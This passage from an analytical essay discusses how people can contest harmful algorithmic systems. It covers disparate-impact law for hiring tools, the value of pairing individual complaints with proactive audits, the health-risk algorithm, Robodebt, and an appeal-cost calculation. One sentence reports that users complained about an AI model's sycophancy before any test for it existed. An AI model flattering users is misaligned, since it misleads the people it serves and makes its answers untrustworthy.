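The government's worry is reasonable. An employer that fears a lawsuit can find it cheaper to adjust its hiring numbers than to fix a bad test, and the Berkeley figures show that a large gap can have an innocent explanation. But a standard based on intent is poorly suited to software. The health-risk algorithm could overlook Black patients without anyone intending to harm them.

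The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate-impact claims in a narrower form. An employer would only need to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Hiring software that predicts how long people will stay would almost certainly meet that standard. The challenger would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap, which is especially hard when several companies' tools in a pipeline each contribute a little. She would also have to name a less problematic alternative that works equally well for the employer.

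These changes remove duties and penalties. Operators can still compare groups for their own purposes, but fewer probably will if they have less legal reason to.

### Whether contestation needs a partner or a replacement

A sceptic could conclude that contestation is a poor way to correct AI systems. Patrols can find harms that nobody complains about, and they don't favour people with the time and confidence to write a letter. On this view, an operator with a limited budget should spend it on patrols. A complaints procedure could make things worse if managers take a lack of complaints as proof that the system works.

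The other reading is that contestation works for the harms people can see and must be combined with other methods to find the rest. Active searches for harm also miss things, because someone must decide beforehand what to look for. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy when users began to complain about it. An audit that compared Robodebt's calculations with the tax records would have found the arithmetic correct. It took people with irregular work, using their payslips, to show what was wrong with averaging income.

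The partner can be someone other than the operator, such as a public-interest group. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people contested AI systems. When a system caused tangible harm to identifiable people, those people usually started the challenge. When the harm was diffuse or hard to attribute to individuals, public-interest groups could act for a whole population, for example by filing class actions, approaching regulators or running media campaigns. The study selected well-documented cases, so it can't show how often such groups take up diffuse harms. Outcomes also depended partly on whether people could trace the harm and point to something tangible, which suggests that these groups need the evidence that patrols produce.

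The second reading is more convincing, but individual challenges add little against flattery, rare disasters and service that is equally poor for everyone. The method paired with them has to find nearly all of those harms. The first reading is right that nobody should rely on challenges alone, but few people propose that. Kaminski and Urban, for example, wanted audits as well as a right to contest.

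Patrols also need challenges to repair individual harms. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the algorithm passed over many sick Black patients, but they couldn't tell from an average of one extra chronic condition which patients should have had a place. A hospital that learned of the fault could write to patients who had several serious conditions and just missed the cut-off, explain that it had ranked people by cost, and invite them to ask for a review. Patients could then add information missing from their records, such as appointments they couldn't get to.

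Such a letter, unlike a general notice, goes to people with a better than average chance of being right. In the earlier example, a court had wronged one of a hundred litigants, and none of them appealed because each expected a return of $545 from an appeal that cost $1,000. If an audit narrowed the hundred to five, each of the five would expect 0.2 × $5,000 + 0.8 × $500 = $1,400, so an appeal would be worth its cost.
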